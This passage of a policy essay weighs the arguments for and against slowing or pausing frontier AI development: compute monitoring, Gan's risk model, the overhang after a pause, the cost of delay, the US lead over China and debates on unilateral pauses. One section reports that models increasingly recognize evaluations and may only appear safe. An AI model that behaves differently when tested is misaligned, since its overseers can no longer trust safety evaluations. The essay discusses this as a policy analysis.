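Limiting only frontier AI is fairly easy at first, because few companies can train a frontier model. The limit gets harder to keep narrow as training needs less computing power. Carlsmith points out that governments can monitor chips much more easily than research into algorithms, so any computing power that escapes the limit becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations today will take about 10^24 in three years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could then train it in two years. After about five years, enforcers would therefore have to accept that some training escapes the limit, monitor smaller computers, or restrict research, as MIRI's draft does.

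This may take longer than calculated, because a cap on computing for capability research should also slow the fall in training costs. Carlsmith adds that frontier AI depends on a very specific supply chain for chips, which gives governments some leverage.

The other difficulty is that safety research often makes models more capable. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on people's preferences between answers, and that method also turned the models into popular products. A slowdown that exempted safety research would have allowed work on this method to continue.

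Gan tested how much this overlap matters. A regulator had to fix the division of computing power in advance, without knowing which of 13 versions of safety research was true. In the worst case, the fixed division left the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would have. Knowing whether safety research also advanced capability would have removed that loss, while knowing whether it was unproductive would not have reduced it.

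Whether a limit on frontier AI stays narrow depends mostly on how long it lasts. For a year or two, regulators can watch a handful of companies and leave almost everyone else alone. Over decades, it would look to AI researchers like a general pause, although doctors and programmers could still use existing models. This is awkward for people who think safety research needs many years, because a slowdown that long is the hardest to keep targeted.

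### Whether safety research would use the time

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would harm safety research and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards.

Safety researchers learn by trying a method on a model and seeing how it fails. If nobody trains better models, researchers have to keep working on old ones, and they may perfect methods that fail on the next generation.

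Belrose's objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei has said the models of that time were too weak to be worth studying for deception. By late 2026, researchers had plenty of real misbehavior to study. Under a targeted slowdown, they could also keep working on the best models that exist. The objection still holds for dangers that appear only in models nobody has built yet.

#### The jump after a pause

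The jump would come from the overhang of unused progress that builds up during a pause. If available computing power doubles every six months and the amount needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a company that stopped training for a year could resume with a run effectively twelve times as large as its last one. Without the pause, it would have reached that scale in several smaller steps and could have studied each model along the way.

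Some commenters on *AI pause will likely backfire* accused Belrose of attacking a straw man. They thought a pause would be useful only if people spent it setting up rules to reduce the risk afterwards. One commenter conceded part of her argument, that progress might partly catch up after a pause, so that powerful AI arrives later but "crunch time is shortened". Crunch time is the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous, when models are most worth studying.

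In Gan's model, if a company halves the share of computing power it spends on capability research, progress that would have taken 18 months takes 4.1 months longer. If its total computing power were not growing, the same cut would add 7.5 months, so growth in computing power cancels almost half of the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models international agreements on AI and shares many of these assumptions. Its benchmark is a pause in which computing power also stops growing. A ban on training alone would not stop that growth, because companies could keep buying chips.

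Regulators could avoid much of the jump by lifting a limit in steps, or by slowing training instead of stopping it. Even if companies caught up completely, they would only be where they would have been without the pause. The overhang is therefore a weak reason to reject a pause, though it is a good reason to plan the end of one carefully.

### What moving computing power to safety might achieve

Gan takes the model's main risk figures from the AI Futures Project's example. In that example, the last stretch before AI outperforms top human experts lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of takeover. At full speed, the company in the model uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

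Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later risk by e^(−S). If H is the total risk added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H).

Gan's best-known result amounts to roughly halving the total risk, H, from about 1.39 (a 75% probability) to about 0.71 (a 51% probability).

The company achieves this by taking computing power only from customers. Raising the share for safety research to a constant 15% lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58%, and doing more of the research early lowers it further. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against more of the later danger, and because computing power is worth less to customers while the models are still weaker.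 Customers give up services worth about two average months of the period.

| Policy in the model | Longest delay to any capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| Constant 15% for safety research, taken from customers | None | 58% |
| Most safety research done early, taken from customers | None | 51% |
| Pause at the start, with computing power frozen | 12 months | 40% (assumed) |
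| Much larger cuts to customers, plus cuts to capability research | About 3–5 months | 15–21% |

The 51% is weaker evidence than it seems that a company can make AI much safer without slowing down, because Gan assumed how productive safety research is rather than measuring it. Gan chose a productivity at which a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for regulation based on risk assessments.

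*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) relies on the same assumption. Knowledge builds up by about 0.086 a month, so a year's pause multiplies later risk by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, which lowers the total from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds about 0.02, because the model in use at that stage is not yet very dangerous. The resulting total of 0.51 gives a probability of 40%.

Gan's model cannot show that a slowdown is unnecessary, because it assumes that a year's pause does better than the 51% schedule. It also cannot show that time helps, because Gan assumed that too. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as the model assumes, slowing capability research would by itself raise the risk.

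The best source of computing power for safety research also depends on what share of computing power capability research already uses. Gan finds that when this share is above about 64%, customers lose less, for the same gain in safety, if the computing power comes from cutting capability research than if it is taken from them directly. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. That spending includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could still be below 64%.

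Gan also assumes in the baseline that safety knowledge keeps its value as models improve. Belrose doubted this, and nobody has good evidence about it for models that outperform human experts.

#### Knowing whether it worked

Iyer (2026), in *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, expects a slowdown to appear to work very well until things suddenly go wrong five to ten years later. Models are getting better at recognizing tests, so researchers could spend the extra time producing models that only look safe. Iyer cites results from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which the rate at which models recognized tests, when asked afterwards, rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

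In other figures from the same post, however, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is therefore unclear whether models are mentioning less often that they have noticed a test, but they do seem to notice more tests. This apparent increase is a strong objection to a slowdown that ends when test scores look good, but a weaker objection to one that gives researchers time to find better evidence than test scores.

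Decker concludes from the same difficulty that nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, so a call to pause until then is a call to stop forever. That would follow if resuming development required certainty, but Decker himself does not think people need it. He compares alignment to learning a foreign language, where nobody can prove that two speakers mean the same thing by a word, yet they communicate well enough. Supporters of a slowdown can accept "well enough" as the standard for alignment and ask what evidence would meet it.

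### What delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as an illustration, that advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to 20 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, so a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. A 20-year delay would have to lower it by about 5 points.

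The economic cost is also large. If advanced AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, a one-year delay would leave the world economy about 1% smaller in every later year than without the delay. With world output at around $120 trillion, that is about $1.2 trillion a year, and more as the economy grows.

A targeted slowdown should sacrifice less than these figures suggest, because people would keep existing models and specialized tools. It would still postpone the benefits that depend on a general model better than today's, and those may include some of the largest benefits.

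#### Whether a pause could become permanent

The case for a slowdown changes if the delay never ends. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In this view, AI progress comes only from steadily improving chips and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare investors away and cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, leaving better chips as the only source of progress.

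Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that she sees little risk of people stopping AI development and then failing to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a man on fire who refuses to let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little.

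There is some historical evidence for both sides. Biologists resumed most recombinant DNA work about seven months after pausing it. But American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years, until 2012, although reactors produce reliable power with little pollution. Fear was only partly responsible, since high costs also had much to do with it.

wolajacy's argument is stronger against a general pause than against a targeted slowdown. A company that could still sell its existing models would keep its revenue, its staff and most of its reasons to buy chips. Investors would probably pay less for its shares, since much of their value depends on future models, but a fall in share prices is a long way from a funding collapse. If the money did dry up, Grace's point is that another generation could start again, at the price of a longer delay. The risk of a permanent stop is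 still a good reason to give any limit a clear resumption condition and a date for review.

### How far a lead over China goes

If the United States slows down alone and China continues at its normal pace, the time the United States can gain before China catches up equals its lead, however much it slows. Suppose the lead is 12 months. If American companies slow to half speed, China catches up after 24 months. The American companies make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain 12 months. If they slow to a quarter of their normal speed, China catches up after 16 months. They make 4 months' worth of progress in that time, so they again gain 12 months.

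American companies can gain more time if China slows down too. If export controls and better security cut China's pace to three-quarters of normal, they could work at half speed and would stay ahead for 48 months. In that time they would make the progress that takes 24 months at normal speed, so they would gain two years.

Amodei holds a similar view. Iyer quotes him as relying mostly on "each side slowing itself down", along with American efforts to block theft and shipments to China. He sees a strong chance of gaining at least an extra year or two for safety, and a small chance of gaining more.

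Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so they consider an agreement with China likely to be necessary. They don't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping to do the research.

The two sides disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If two years would be enough, the lead over China and export controls might provide most of that time, but if it takes ten, China would have to cooperate. The evidence favors the longer estimate, or at least gives little support to the shorter one. METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models of July 2026, which are much weaker than a superintelligence. But nobody can reliably forecast a research breakthrough.

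The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China.

A failed early pause risks using up the lead. A participant in the 2023 debate over pausing supported a binding agreement among the great powers, but argued that a pause would do much more good later and that slowing early without such an agreement leaves less room to stop when it matters most. The AI Futures Project would answer that an agreement may need someone to move first.

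### One company pausing alone

At the start of November 2026, Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" (Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which supporters of SURA believe that a company worried about AI should stop regardless of what its competitors do, that its worried employees should resign, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

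Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Humanity would then have to survive under Plan C, his name for everything else. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) summarizes Plan C as a strategy in which the companies that take alignment seriously would first build the largest lead they can. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they would agree among themselves to pause and devote their efforts to safety. They would then release an aligned AI at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

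Alexander objects that SURA would ruin Plan C. He argues that if the most careful companies stopped and their most careful employees resigned, less careful people would be in front at the critical moment.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies that Plan C is in practice the same as racing. He argues that each side believes it has good intentions and accelerates to stay ahead of the others, and that a rule everyone can use to justify racing makes the world worse. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to use for safety, which would make the final pause in Plan C too short for much research.

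In a later defense, Alexander compares SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Ben Pace, of the team behind the online forum LessWrong, quotes this defense at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) but prefers a different comparison. In his version, drug cartels are planning to overthrow a government, and a militia plans to do it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace doubts that the government should thank the militia.

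Unlike a Ukrainian victory, a careful AI company's victory could itself risk human extinction, if the superintelligence it built were misaligned. Suppose a careless company's superintelligence would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful company's would have a 40% chance, it matters a great deal which company gets there first. If the careful company's would have a 78% chance, staying in the race achieves little and may make everyone go faster. Alexander's argument needs a large gap in risk between the companies, and no company has published evidence that establishes one.

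Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he tentatively expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even under Plan C. He also thinks the practical differences between the two camps are smaller than they appear, since both support a global pause.

#### Irving's conditional pause

The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, one leading company announces that it has stopped all frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too. It moves the people who did this work to alignment research and products, and invites other companies and governments to help improve the terms. If nobody follows, it resumes training.

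A company acting alone can choose which of its own teams and projects to pause, without waiting for competitors to agree on what counts as capability research. It also keeps most of its staff and revenue, which answers Alexander's fear that the careful company would disappear.

Whether a company should pause in the hope that others join depends on how likely they are to join and how much harm a failed pause would do. Suppose a pause that others joined would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, while a failed one would raise it by half a point because less careful companies would gain ground. The pause is then worth trying if its chance of success is above about 5%. A company with a lead of less than a month might expect more harm from failure, since it could lose first place after even a short complete halt.

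Irving also disputes the idea that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors would do, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. A halt to training is much easier to understand. But his own proposal has some of the same difficulty, because the company must judge whether others have really followed before it decides to resume.

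Irving's argument about limited pauses is stronger than Alexander's. Alexander gives a good reason for a careful company not to leave the race for good, but a much weaker reason to reject a pause that the company can end. Anthropic set a mild precedent when it delayed pretraining for six weeks but continued its other capability research. A company that followed Irving's plan would give up more and set a clearer example for its competitors.

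### Why some want a halt and others want no slowdown

People who consider a targeted slowdown too weak argue that it would only delay companies from building dangerous AI. If slower training delays superintelligence by two years, and nobody has learned how to control it by then, the same catastrophe happens two years later. In Gan's model, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 75%, even the most demanding policies leave it at about 15%. A halt that ended only when experts had strong evidence of safety would avoid this remaining risk, if governments could enforce it.

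This argument is convincing for anyone who accepts its estimate of the danger. Its weak point is enforcement, because the halt must last for many years, and cheaper training undermines long halts the most. Carlsmith worries that the international institutions needed for such restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development, and that a badly designed agreement could help authoritarian states gain ground. A slowdown could still be a worthwhile first step, since it would give governments practice in monitoring AI companies and time to negotiate.

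The best case against any slowdown combines several of these objections. Belrose doubted that governments could ever set up an effective global pause. If they could, she argued, the powers needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. She also put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since society does not pause most new technologies. Decker adds that pausing now would waste the lead of the companies that care most about safety. On this view, a failed slowdown would help reckless developers, a successful one would concentrate power dangerously, and both would delay cures for sick people.

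Carlsmith answers that anyone who admits that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by holding back, and who still opposes holding back, in effect has a plan "to die" in those cases. He therefore thinks the argument is strongest for building the means to slow down, so that governments have the option if the evidence gets worse. Skeptics can accept this more easily than an immediate slowdown, and Decker could do so without changing his forecast. Belrose's fear of tyranny is a serious objection to policing every computer in the world for decades, but a much weaker one to auditing how a few very large companies use their chips.
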